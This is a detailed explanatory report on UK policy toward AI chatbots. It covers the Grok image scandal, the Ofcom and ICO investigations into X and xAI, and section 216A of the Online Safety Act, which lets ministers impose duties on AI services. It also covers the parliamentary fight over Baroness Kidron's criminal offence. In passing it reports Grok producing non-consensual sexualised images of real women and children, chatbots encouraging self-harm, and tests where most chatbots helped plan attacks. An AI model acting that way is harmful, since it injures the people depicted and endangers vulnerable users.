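Campaigners complained about the Act's treatment of chatbots for most of 2025, and by December ministers had agreed to look at it. The issue became urgent in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Ofcom could investigate the social network where those pictures spread, but not the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app.

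### Warnings in 2025

In April 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity named after Molly Russell, called Ofcom's response to chatbots "muddled and confused". Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties, according to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*. If the Act had loopholes, he wanted Ofcom to explain how to close them. The *Wall Street Journal* had just reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products.

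Mark Bunting of Ofcom answered questions from a committee of MPs that week. He called the legal position "not entirely clear" and thought the Act covered character chatbots in some circumstances but not all. He also said the Act probably did not cover merely chatting with a chatbot, and that Ofcom would be happy to work with government and Parliament to build on the legislation. Parliament had therefore heard the substance of the problem about eight months before Ofcom published a similar account in December, though Bunting had qualified it with "probably".

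The government's own account was less clear. In November, a minister overstated what the Act did for private chats in an answer to the House of Lords. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, took a different position in her evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December, which Ofcom cites for the government's commitment to look at how chatbots should be regulated. Wiggin's *Online chatbots* notes that she had singled out chatbots as a concern. It also mentions lawsuits against AI companies in the United States and incidents in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm.

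These warnings were mostly about what a chatbot might say to a child or to a lonely or suicidal person, but the scandal that followed was about pictures.

X was already under pressure for other reasons. In November 2025, more than 30 MPs and peers from several parties asked Ofcom to urgently investigate whether the platform was meeting its duties under the Act, the political news site PoliticsHome reported.

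### What people made with Grok, and what X and xAI changed

Reports emerged in late 2025 that Grok would "undress" people in photographs. Users could prompt it to produce photo-realistic images of women and children with their clothes removed. Simmons & Simmons describe a "deluge" of such images on X. Grok had its own account on X, so users could create and share the images on the same service.

X's first public response put the responsibility on users. At the start of January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

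xAI then changed the tool overnight, but Kendall was not satisfied. In a statement reproduced in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, she called it "an insult and totally unacceptable" that Grok still allowed people to make these images if they paid. She reminded xAI that the Act included a power to block services, and she expected Ofcom to announce its next steps in "days not weeks".

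By 15 January X had told Ofcom and the public that the Grok account could no longer create intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. Kendall also welcomed it and credited the Act with giving the government "the tools to hold X to account" (City AM, *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*).

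It is doubtful that the changes fully worked. The UK government said in February that its action had "led to the function being removed", whereas Ofcom had attributed the claim to X. Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people on request, even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

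### Why Ofcom investigated X and not xAI

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect UK users. X met the deadline, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Ofcom clearly had the power to do this, because X is a social network and its users were seeing the images there.

The investigation is about X's systems. Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to remove, so it did not have to decide whether each picture was illegal. It set out to examine whether X had:

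- assessed the risk of UK users seeing illegal content, and updated that assessment before making any significant change to the service;
- taken appropriate steps to prevent people from seeing priority illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent;
- taken illegal content down swiftly once it knew about it;
- had regard to users' privacy; and
- assessed the risks to children and used effective age checks to keep them away from pornography.

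The duty to update the risk assessment may prove especially important. The law firm Katten, in *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), understands Ofcom to be asking whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before it introduced or modified the Grok feature. X could have breached that duty even if it later removed every illegal image promptly.

xAI was a harder case. It too replied to Ofcom on 9 January, and Ofcom asked it for urgent clarification of how it was protecting people in the UK. On 3 February Ofcom announced that it was not investigating xAI "at this time". The illegal content duties did not cover images that the standalone Grok service made for one user, so Ofcom could not investigate their creation.

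Suppose someone used the standalone app to make an illegal picture of a colleague and then posted it on X. X's duties applied to the post, but xAI had no illegal content duty that applied when its software made the picture. If the person kept the picture on their phone, neither company had a duty under the Act to do anything about it.

Criminal law had fewer gaps. Possessing a sexual image of a child, real or artificial, was already an offence, and so was sharing an intimate image of anyone without their consent. From 6 February, creating or requesting such an intimate image was also an offence. Wiggin's *Grok controversy* notes that the government made this a priority offence, a category the Act ranked among the most serious. From that date, someone who asked the standalone app to digitally undress a colleague could be committing a priority offence, but the company that supplied the picture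 still had no duty under the Act to reduce that risk.

Ofcom still had some power over xAI after its announcement. It was still demanding answers from xAI about the risks its service posed, and was considering an investigation into whether the app's age checks kept children away from pornography. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology regulation, is therefore too broad in summarising the announcement as a finding that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. The site's timeline of the X case, which runs to October, shows no investigation into the age checks.

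The government's argument for changing the law therefore rested on how Grok generated the images, which was less visible than their appearance on X. Ofcom already had powers over the images that X's users were seeing. Extending the Act to standalone chatbots would have let Ofcom ask why the model generated them, wherever people used it.

### How far the X investigation has got

Kendall had asked for an update within days. Ofcom opened its investigation quickly but warned in February that such cases typically take months. On 17 February it announced an audit in which its researchers would use X, and Grok on X, through Ofcom-managed accounts and devices.

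On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case by no longer pursuing X's duties to protect children. It had found that accounts whose users had not proved they were adults could still reach pornography behind X's age gates. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), this happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X had fixed the problem when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom did not decide whether X had breached these duties, and said it might return to them if new information emerged.

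The remaining part of the case is the closest to the original scandal. It concerns whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content and properly handled reports and complaints about it. The News International described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. According to the case page, however, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had failed. If it finds such grounds, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision.

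The case was still open at the start of December 2026, nearly eleven months after it began. Ofcom had said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. Even a finding against X would not settle what the Act requires of a standalone chatbot, because the case concerns content on a social network.

News outlets also said in October that X had met targets for reviewing reports of suspected hate and terrorist content more quickly. Those targets come from commitments X made to Ofcom in May and have little to do with Grok.

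Kendall had raised the possibility of blocking X or Grok in January, but this was never an immediate prospect. Ofcom said in February that the law sets a high bar for asking a court to block a site, and that it was unlikely to do so routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. By mid-January, Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms under the Act and issued six fines. One was against an AI "nudification" site, which makes people in photographs appear naked, but the fine was for lacking robust age checks.

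### The Novi case

Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi, the company behind the AI companion site joi.com, three days after it opened the X investigation. Because the Novi case concerns a companion chatbot, it at first appears to be the test case for standalone chatbots that the Grok affair did not provide.

Ofcom seems to be treating joi.com as a site that allows user-generated pornography. The case is about pornography and age checks, but Ofcom did not bring it under Part 5 of the Act, which covers providers' own pornography. Its case page instead cites section 12, which contains the duties of user-to-user services to protect children, and section 36, which covers assessing whether children can access a service. Ofcom had extended its age-check programme to sites that allow user-generated pornography in July 2025.

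If that is right, joi.com is already a regulated user-to-user service, and its provider has illegal content duties for anything its users share with each other. Ofcom has not said that it is investigating compliance with those duties. A decision against Novi could show what age checks Ofcom expects from a companion site, and perhaps how it classifies such sites. It would reveal little about companion apps with no sharing between users.

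### The data protection investigation

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, could investigate xAI directly. The law it enforces applies to organisations that decide how to use personal data, whether or not their chatbots let users share content or search the web. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and a fake image made from it usually is too.

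The ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into X and xAI on 3 February, the same day Ofcom said it was not investigating xAI. Ofcom's formal investigation was into the company that provides X, although Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Faces Second UK Probe for Grok Sexualized Images* (2026) counted the ICO's investigation of xAI as the company's second in the UK.

The ICO is examining whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. It planned to examine their legal grounds for using the data and their technical design choices, both when they developed Grok and when they released it. The investigation therefore covers earlier decisions than Ofcom's case against X, which starts from what users might encounter on the platform. The ICO's maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of annual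 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is lower than the maximum under the Online Safety Act.

In February the ICO had not reached a view on whether either company had broken the law, and it said it would not comment further while it investigated.

Rei-Anderson, the Edinburgh Napier law lecturer, saw the ICO's involvement as a reason not to rush changes to the Online Safety Act, arguing that privacy law already offered another way to act on Grok's failures. That is a good argument for fake images of real people, but a weaker one for the conversations that had worried campaigners in 2025, because a chatbot can encourage someone to kill themselves without misusing anyone's personal data.

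### What the February press release promised

The government published its plan on 15 February, twelve days after Ofcom explained why it could not investigate the standalone app's illegal images. The press release covered much more than chatbots. The government committed to some measures and left others to a consultation on children's wellbeing online, due to start in March.

| Measure | What the government said it would do | Planned route |
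|---|---|---|
| Illegal content duties for all AI chatbot providers | Introduce them | Amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill |
| Restrictions on children's use of AI chatbots | Consult | New powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, for use after the consultation |
| A minimum age for social media, and limits on features such as infinite scrolling | Consult | The same new powers |
| Safeguards to stop children sending or receiving nude images | Consult | Not specified |
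| Preserving a child's social media data after their death | Introduce it | Amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill |

Whether a 13-year-old should be able to have an AI companion at all was a question for the consultation, although a parent could easily have read the announcement as a promise to control how children use chatbots.

In the main text of the press release, the government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers" to follow the illegal content duties, but the notes for editors mentioned only an amendment that would "allow the government to require" this of chatbots outside the Act. The release gave no date for using the new power. Its references to acting "within months" were mainly about the consultation's findings.

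The notes also described the problem too narrowly, as one of "chatbots not currently in scope". An amendment limited to services outside the Act would not have addressed the private replies of chatbots already in scope. Ministers eventually obtained a wider power than the notes suggested.

News coverage was in some ways more careful than the government's own summary. The *Financial Times*, as quoted by Rei-Anderson, reported that ministers would "seek powers" to bring chatbots such as Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT "clearly within the scope" of the Act. "Seek powers" made it plain that the powers did not exist yet, and "clearly" allowed that some of these products might already be partly covered.

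DW put "UK targets all AI chatbots" in its headline and wrote of a "planned change". Its opening sentence went further, reporting that providers "will be held responsible" for preventing illegal "or harmful" content. The future tense was fair, but the government had not promised to make chatbot providers responsible for all harmful content. Someone who read only the headline and that sentence would have expected a broader law, and probably a quicker one, than the notes for editors described.

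### First reactions

Child-safety groups welcomed the announcement but wanted the government to go further. Burrows, who had accused Ofcom of dodging the question ten months earlier, now called the plan a "welcome downpayment". He thought families could see improvements within months, including action against high-risk chatbots, and urged Starmer to commit to a new Online Safety Act with stronger regulation.

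Chris Sherwood, chief executive of the children's charity NSPCC, said that much of the package matched what the charity had been asking for, including stronger action from AI tools to stop harmful content at its source. He thought the measures would protect children far better than a blanket ban on social media for under-16s, if the government delivered them swiftly. Both statements appeared in the UK government's own press release, which was unlikely to quote the package's harshest critics. Both men were responding to the whole package, and chatbots were a small part of what they discussed.

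Rei-Anderson was more sceptical on 27 February, before the government had published its amendment, and objected to the word "loophole". The word suggests a small omission from a law that otherwise fits, whereas the whole Act is structured around limiting how illegal and harmful content spreads between people. Its risk assessment duties, for example, require user-to-user providers to consider how easily, quickly and widely their service may disseminate content, which is an odd thing to ask about a chatbot reply that only one person will see. The same duties refer to "algorithms", which the Act never defines, and Rei-Anderson was unsure whether the word included a language model or only the systems that choose what appears in a user's feed.

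This criticism is persuasive about the Act as it stood in February, and it suggests that ministers would need to rewrite some duties as well as extend them. It does not show that the Act was the wrong law for regulating chatbots. A duty to assess and reduce risks can apply to a product that talks to one person at a time, if the law specifies which risks the provider must look for.

Rei-Anderson also raised two worries about going too far, one of them about open-source development. Hugging Face, a website that hosts other people's AI models for download, might struggle to assess each one for the illegal material it could produce. How serious this is depends on whether the eventual rules apply to sites that only supply model files, or just to services where people use the models.

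The other worry was privacy. A provider might conclude that it could meet its duties only by monitoring individual conversations, and people tell chatbots things they would never post on a social network. OpenAI was already doing some monitoring. Its automated systems had flagged an account for "furtherance of violent activities", and the company suspended the account but did not tell the Canadian authorities. The account holder later carried out a school shooting, and Canada's AI minister summoned the company to explain. The case could support monitoring, because OpenAI's systems had picked up a dangerous person, but it could also support the privacy objection, because a legal duty could make it routine to examine what everyone else types to a chatbot.

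## What section 216A lets ministers bring into scope

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act and came into force on the day of Royal Assent. Section 216A lets the Secretary of State use regulations to amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act, provided the change serves one of two purposes. "Amend" includes repealing a provision or applying it to something new.

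Section 216A lets ministers bring into scope almost any online product that uses generative AI, and some services that do not. Nothing comes into scope under this power until ministers make regulations, and they can choose how much of the power to use.

### The two purposes

Regulations must be "for or in connection with" reducing the risk of harm to people in the UK from:

- illegal AI-generated content; or
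- the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

The first purpose covers AI-generated content that amounts to any offence within the Act, whether or not the offence is on the priority list, and whichever service the content appears on. If someone makes an illegal image with an AI tool and posts it on a forum that has no AI features, regulations could give the forum's provider stricter duties for that image than for an illegal photograph. Section 216A does not stop ministers from using the power to alter the legal position of services that are not AI services, and according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Clement-Jones asked for an assurance that they would not do so.

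The second purpose is about what people do with AI, so it can apply even if the chatbot's reply is lawful. For example, a message asking someone to confirm a delivery address is lawful in itself, but a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write ten thousand of them is using it to facilitate fraud.

This purpose covers only priority offences. On 18 March, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, told the House of Lords about tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that eight out of ten chatbots would help users planning attacks in the United States, for example with tactical advice or possible sites. Her scenarios included attacks on a synagogue and a school. Parallel Parliament records her complaint that the government's amendment did not deal with chatbots that would plan many crimes. She is only partly right, because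 terrorism is a priority offence, so the second purpose would probably cover help with attacking a synagogue. But murder is not a priority offence. If a school shooter had no political, religious, racial or ideological cause, ministers would have to rely on another offence, such as one involving weapons.

### What counts as an AI service

An AI service is an internet service that can generate AI-generated content, or part of which can, "no matter what proportion" of its content is AI-generated. It does not have to search the web or let users share anything, and it does not have to be a chatbot. In Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, the law firm expected the power to bring a significantly wider range of chatbots within the rules. The definition also takes in:

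- image, video and music generators, including those with no public gallery;
- online word processors and email services that offer to draft text;
- search engines that put an AI-written summary above the results;
- voice assistants in smart speakers; and
- the websites of shops, banks and councils that have an AI customer-service bot.

In the last case, the whole website counts as the AI service because part of it can generate content. Read literally, the second purpose would then cover a fraud committed through a bank's ordinary payment page, even if the bot was not involved. The government showed no sign of wanting this. In its *Delegated powers memorandum*, it said it was concerned about generative AI services, "in particular chatbots".

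The definition of an AI service does not include the exemptions that the Act gives other services. A company's internal assistant is currently outside the Act because only a closed group of staff can use it, but it could still be an AI service if staff reach it over the internet. Ministers would have to write an exemption into the regulations to leave it out.

The meaning of "AI-generated" is also unclear. Section 216A defines "AI" only as short for artificial intelligence, and lets regulations define the rest. They may need to specify whether the output of predictive text, machine translation and grammar checkers counts. Some older customer-service bots choose between replies that staff wrote in advance, and it would be odd to call those replies AI-generated.

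The final scope will probably be narrower than the definition, so the definition is a poor guide to which companies will eventually have duties. Kidron said officials had told her they had drafted the definition as widely as possible and intended to narrow it in the regulations. They could not guarantee that the final measures would cover generative AI or search at all.

### Models that run on a user's own computer

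Some developers publish AI models that anyone can download. With suitable software, a user can then generate text or images on their own computer without an internet connection. Software running offline is not an internet service, so it is not an AI service either. If an app runs a small model on the user's phone but sends harder questions to the company's servers, at least the online part would count as an AI service.

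A website that only offers models for download is an internet service, but it seems to fall outside the definition of an AI service because supplying a file is different from generating content with it. If the site also lets visitors try a model in their browser, part of it can generate content, so it becomes an AI service. This partly answers Rei-Anderson's concern about Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models. The case for regulating such a site as an AI service is much stronger for models people can use there than for those they can only download.

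Ministers might still be able to regulate the distribution of model files. The first purpose is to reduce the risk from illegal AI-generated content, whether or not an AI service produced it. Ministers could argue that a duty on sites that distribute models would reduce the illegal content people later generate and share. Section 216A does not mention such a duty, so this would be a more contentious use of the power than regulating a chatbot.

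The government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material for the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new criminal offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create such material. The offence does not cover ordinary image models that people could misuse. Jonathan Hall KC noted in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Round 2* (2026) that section 216A does not make it illegal to possess or pass on any model.

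### What regulations may do

Section 216A lists many things that regulations may do. Most of them apply existing parts of the Online Safety Act to AI services.

| Subject | What regulations could do |
|---|---|
| Illegal content duties | Give providers of AI services the duties of user-to-user or search providers, or similar ones. These include the related duties on user reports, complaints, free expression, privacy and record-keeping. |
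| Content beyond the priority list | Apply those duties to all illegal AI-generated content, even where the equivalent duty on other services covers only priority illegal content. |
| Fraudulent advertising | Apply the duties that the Act reserves for certain categories of large service, whether or not AI made the advertisement. |
| CSEA reporting | Require providers to report AI-generated CSEA content, as section 66 requires of user-to-user and search services. |
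| Fees | Make providers contribute to the cost of regulation. |
| Ofcom's powers | Let Ofcom demand information, fine providers, write guidance and codes, and issue notices about AI-generated terrorism and CSEA content. |
| Ofcom's own duties | Require Ofcom to assess the risks of AI services for its register of risks. |
| Definitions | Change the Act's definitions, including those of user-to-user and search services. |
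| Foreign providers | Cover AI services provided from abroad that have links with the UK. |

The duties can cover the design of an AI service as well as what it generates. Regulations could therefore require a provider to deal with a risk before releasing a product, as long as the risk relates to illegal AI-generated content.

Because the power extends beyond the priority list, ministers could require providers to prevent chatbot replies containing other illegal content. This could make a real difference, because a user-to-user provider's main duty for such content is only to take it down once the provider knows about it. Taking down a private reply achieves little, since the only person who could see it has probably already read it.

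The notices about terrorism and CSEA content may be the most contentious item. Under the existing Act, they let Ofcom require a provider to use approved technology to find such material. The government accepted in a human-rights memorandum, the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), that regulations might let Ofcom require new providers to scan private communications. It considered that this interference with privacy would be justified, but it could not give a definitive analysis until ministers had decided what the regulations would contain.

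Ministers could also use the power over definitions to simplify the rules. When an assistant searches the web for some answers, the duties that apply may currently depend on who controls the search engine and whether the user made a search request. Regulations could remove the assistant from the definition of a search service and apply a single set of duties to everything it generates.

The same power lets ministers take AI services out of the Act's definitions or stop particular provisions from applying to illegal AI-generated content. Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservative opposition, warned that a future government might use the power to remove all regulation of AI. That would be hard to justify legally, because regulations made under the power must be for, or in connection with, reducing the risk of harm. A minister could remove a duty to replace it with a better one, but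 would struggle to defend removing it just to save companies money.

The list in section 216A is not exhaustive. In *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, England and Fox (2026) of the Hansard Society, which researches how Parliament makes law, pointed out that a power which "includes" certain things is not limited to them. They thought ministers could also use the power to create criminal offences. Hall had already reached the same conclusion, though he said he might have missed something, and suggested amending the section to rule this out. The final text does not rule it out.

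### Exemptions and limits

Ministers can exempt particular kinds of AI service from particular duties, or make rules for just one kind. They can also make different rules for different tools on the same service, so they could regulate an assistant's image generator but not its text replies.

Ministers could also set thresholds that a service must meet before certain duties apply to it. The Act already does this for the largest services it covers, using factors such as the number of users and what a service lets them do. Section 216A lets ministers create a similar system for AI services and give themselves a further power to set the thresholds. A company might therefore have to wait for a second set of regulations to learn whether all the duties in the first set applied to it. England and Fox warned that Parliament might examine regulations made under a further power less closely than those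 made under section 216A.

Ministers can choose the exemptions and thresholds, but section 216A also sets limits they cannot waive. The most important is that they can use the power only for its two purposes. They could not use it simply to make a companion chatbot less flattering or less habit-forming, because a reply can be manipulative without being illegal or helping anyone commit a priority offence.

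Regulations also may not amend section 234, which defines "harm" as physical or psychological harm. If ministers could change that definition, they could widen their own power, since both purposes refer to harm. This protection is incomplete because the purposes also depend on the meanings of "illegal content" and "priority offence", which come from section 59, and ministers can amend that section. Any such amendment would have to serve one of the two purposes, and a court can strike down regulations that go beyond the power Parliament gave.

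If ministers extend the regulations to providers outside the UK, the regulations must include tests equivalent to those in section 4 of the Online Safety Act. A service can meet those tests through its UK audience or through the risk it poses to people in the UK. The government's delegated powers memorandum mentions only the risk test, but a foreign chatbot that is popular in the UK could be in scope because of its audience alone, even if it has good safeguards.

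Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft. They can reject a draft but cannot amend it. If MPs supported duties for companion apps but objected to a fee in the same draft, they would have to accept both or reject both.

### A large assistant

Three hypothetical services show how much section 216A leaves to ministers. The first is an assistant like ChatGPT, with millions of UK users. It can search the web, generate images and share a conversation through a public link.

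The chatbot is clearly an AI service, and its UK audience would satisfy the test for a foreign provider. The Act already partly covers it because of its sharing and search features. The main gap in that coverage is private replies that come only from the model.

Regulations could close that gap by applying the illegal content duties to everything the assistant generates. They could also require its provider to pay fees, report AI-generated CSEA content and, if the assistant carried paid advertisements, deal with fraudulent ones.

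Ministers need not do any of this. They could regulate only the services that are now entirely outside the Act, which is how they described the plan in February. A small chatbot with no sharing or search would then have duties for its private replies, while the large assistant's private replies would stay unregulated because other parts of the product were already in the Act. To avoid this inconsistency, the regulations would have to cover AI-generated replies on both kinds of service.

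### A small companion app

The second service is a companion app run by two people in another country. It offers only text conversations and has 3,000 users in the UK. Users cannot share anything with each other, and the companion does not search the web.

The app's provider has no duties under the Act. Because the app is an AI service, regulations could impose the illegal content duties on it, but only if it has a link with the UK. Whether 3,000 users is a significant number is open to argument. If it is not, and the app does not target the UK market, there would be a link only if Ofcom had reasonable grounds to think that the app posed a material risk of significant harm to people there.

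Whether the app is covered could then depend on the type of threshold. If ministers set a minimum number of users, the app would probably fall outside the Act, however dangerous its replies were. If they based the threshold on what a service does, they could include every app that simulates a personal relationship. They could also apply the main duties to small providers but exempt them from others, such as fees.

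Age limits for the app would have to come from a different power. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced plans to keep under-18s away from chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. That plan relies on section 214A. If regulations under both sections went ahead, the two developers could have to check users' ages under section 214A and deal with illegal replies under section 216A.

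### A retailer's bot

The third service is a furniture shop's website with a bot that answers questions about deliveries and returns. The bot runs on another company's language model and uses information from the site. It is normally outside the Act today.

Because the bot writes its own replies, the shop's whole website is an AI service. Regulations could therefore require the shop to assess the risk that the bot would produce illegal content, or that someone would use it to commit a priority offence. That risk is probably small if the bot can discuss only furniture. It is larger if a customer can get it to write anything, because the underlying model may be as capable as the one in a general assistant.

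If a shop puts a chatbot on its website, the regulations would have to make clear whether the shop or the model's developer is the provider. The shop can switch the bot off, but the developer trained the model and knows more about how it might fail. Lord Clement-Jones wanted regulations to define control across the AI supply chain and to require providers to share technical documents with Ofcom. Section 216A lets ministers change definitions, so they could define control, but it does not oblige them to do so or to make providers share documents.

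Shops' bots are an obvious candidate for an exemption, which ministers could limit to bots that only help customers with a company's own products. They would have to word it carefully, or the provider of a general chatbot might add a small shop and claim to be a retailer. Ministers could also avoid the need for an exemption by regulating only specified kinds of service that don't include shop bots.

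### Why the government chose a power

The government did not put duties for chatbots directly into the Crime and Policing Bill because, according to its delegated powers memorandum, it did not yet have the evidence to do so. It wanted to consult first to find out which measures would work, and it did not want to wait for another suitable bill afterwards. Ministers Hanson and Levitt gave similar reasons in their letter explaining the amendment to the opposition.

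England and Fox did not accept that unfinished policy justifies taking a power. They pointed out that the government's own guidance advises against taking one simply because there has not been enough time to develop the policy. Parliament had debated the original illegal content duties in a bill, and England and Fox saw no reason except administrative convenience for applying the same duties to AI services by regulations. On a separate power over children's internet access, in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, they argued that the government could finish its consultation before legislating and that Parliament could pass a short bill within weeks. The same argument could apply to section 216A, but it depends on the government finding time for a bill and Parliament agreeing to hurry. Regulations would probably be quicker on a subject this contentious.

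The government also argued that chatbots work differently from social networks and search engines and so might need their own duties. This is a stronger reason for taking time over the details, because many of the Act's existing duties assume that content passes between users or appears in search results. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, also thought chatbots would probably need tailored rules, according to Out-Law News, but he saw this as a drawback because it would add complexity to a law he already considered too prescriptive.

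Another of the government's reasons was consistency, since new duties could resemble those already in the Act and Ofcom could enforce them with similar powers. Parallel Parliament records a minister still defending the plan in April as "a coherent approach under the Online Safety Act". The government went further in the memorandum, calling the use of the power "appropriately constrained and predictable". The purposes do constrain its use, but it is hard to call predictable when ministers can change almost any definition in the Act and decide later whether a furniture shop is covered.

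The government was also more cautious in the memorandum than in its promise in the February press release. It told Parliament that it would make regulations after a period of consultation, "if the evidence supports this course of action". Section 216A does not require the government to consult or to make regulations.

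## How Parliament passed the power and how far the regulations have got

Ministers wanted the power that became section 216A so that they could write rules for chatbots later, but in the House of Lords Baroness Kidron wanted Parliament to make supplying a dangerous chatbot a crime straight away. The Crime and Policing Bill contained both measures for about four weeks in spring 2026, until peers voted by a margin of six to give up the criminal offence.

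### Kidron's offence

The government's Amendment 429B let the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. It did not impose duties on any provider or create any criminal offences.

Kidron's Amendment 422D, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, would have made it an offence:

- to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces certain dangerous content;
- to create, supply or make available a chatbot without assessing the risk that it would produce such content; or
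- for a provider that had identified such a risk, to release the chatbot without taking steps to manage it.

The maximum sentence was five years in prison. The dangerous content included language promoting terrorist offences or "real world violence", and advice on tactics or targets for either. It also included anything that threatened national security or encouraged activity that threatened public safety.

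The amendment was one of a set that Lord Clement-Jones had co-signed. He highlighted Amendment 433, which dealt with features designed to keep children hooked, such as bots that make users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation. The amendments would also have required chatbots to direct users to help when they asked about health, suicide or self-harm.

The offence in Amendment 422D and the power in section 216A only partly overlapped. A chatbot can encourage a dangerous activity without breaking the law, so the amendment would have covered some replies that regulations under section 216A cannot. But it did not mention fraud or images of child sexual abuse, and regulations can cover both. Kidron had tried to deal with abuse images on 2 March, through an amendment on assessing the risk that AI would generate them. The Home Office, which was in charge of the bill, opposed that amendment,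 and it lost by 145 votes to 121.

### The argument about speed and certainty

Kidron wanted immediate action because children were already using these products. On 5 March the mother of Sewell Setzer, the American teenager whose death had prompted Ofcom's 2024 letter, spoke to members of both Houses at Parliament. Kidron said her inbox was filling with similar cases. She thought that taking a power, consulting again and then writing regulations was "kicking the problem down the road". Parallel Parliament records her saying that 45 expert organisations supported her amendments.

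Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister handling the bill, argued that extending the Online Safety Act was the quickest effective route, because the Act already had a regulator with strong enforcement powers. He said a new criminal regime would overlap with the Act and cause confusion and delay.

Kidron's approach would have put obligations in the Act itself instead of leaving a minister to write them. Her text was also unfinished, and she told peers she was willing to work with both sides of the House to perfect it over the following few weeks.

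Each side also accused the other of leaving companies and the public uncertain. Kidron complained that the government's amendment did not define a chatbot. Her amendment's definition covered generative AI systems designed to respond to commands in a way that mimics a human, or to hold conversations that mimic human ones.

Her opponents were more worried about who might go to prison. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Davies of Gower asked whether the criminal would be the engineer who developed the chatbot, the employee who pressed "publish", the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive. He also asked whether Apple would be liable for listing the app in its App Store. Hanson thought the offence might catch people acting in good faith and would leave companies unsure how to comply.

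These were fair criticisms of the wording. Amendment 422D did not say that the supplier had to know about the dangerous content or intend it, and it provided no defence for a company that had taken reasonable care. Courts often presume that a serious offence requires a guilty state of mind, but a developer might have had to wait for a prosecution to find out how that presumption applied to this offence. With millions of people using a chatbot, some of them trying to get harmful content from it, even a careful company could expect an occasional reply that promoted violence.

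The same criticisms apply much less to the offence of releasing a chatbot without a risk assessment, because a company knows whether it has done one. Parliament could have enacted that offence alone, with a definition of an adequate assessment, but peers had to choose between Kidron's package and the government's.

### The argument about enforcement

Kidron had little confidence in the enforcement system that the government wanted to extend. She told peers on 18 March that it had so far produced one fine, of £55,000. Ofcom had actually issued six fines by mid-January, which was still a small number.

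She also asked where a parent could turn when a chatbot was harming their child. Ofcom does not have to act on one family's complaint, and the police have no suspect, because a chatbot is not a person. A criminal offence would have given the police someone to investigate.

Hanson's main reply was that such criminal offences would not work against companies abroad, where he saw some of the greatest risks. Ofcom can fine a foreign provider and ask a court to make internet companies block its service. He also said the offence "would not apply overseas", which may be too strong, because a company that offers a chatbot to people in the UK is arguably making it available here. But Amendment 422D did not expressly cover conduct abroad, and British police would have struggled to bring a foreign developer to court.

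Hanson was more convincing about foreign companies than about individual families. In April Kidron objected that the government's planned regulations did "not extend to enforcement or to redress". She was wrong about enforcement, because the regulations can let Ofcom demand information from AI providers and fine them. Her point about redress was better, because although regulations could make a provider run a complaints procedure, section 216A does not mention any right to have Ofcom take up a person's case.

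### The votes in March and April

On 18 March peers defeated the Home Office by 203 votes to 148 and added Amendment 422D to the bill. Kidron's supporters included 79 Conservatives, 46 Liberal Democrats, 45 crossbenchers (peers who belong to no party group) and nine bishops. Three Labour peers also voted for the amendment, including Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who had co-signed it. Kidron understood that the Conservative Party had not told its peers how to vote.

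Later that day a fairly empty House passed the Home Office's own amendment by 83 votes to 64, giving ministers one of the broadest powers in the bill. All but two of the 83 were Labour peers. Kidron and Clement-Jones voted against it, but most of those who had supported Kidron earlier did not vote.

The House of Commons then considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 14 April, as Beyond the Vote's *Crime and Policing* (2026) shows. MPs rejected Kidron's amendments and proposed a replacement requiring a report to Parliament by the end of the year on progress towards making the regulations.

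Two days later Kidron asked peers to insist on her amendments and so send the amendments back to the Commons. She had met ministers the evening before, but complained that they had agreed to see her only after tabling their alternative. She said she had asked for action on chatbots that groom and coerce children and had been "met with process, not action". Her supporters gave up their speeches to save time, according to Parallel Parliament. The Home Office won the vote by 121 to 115.

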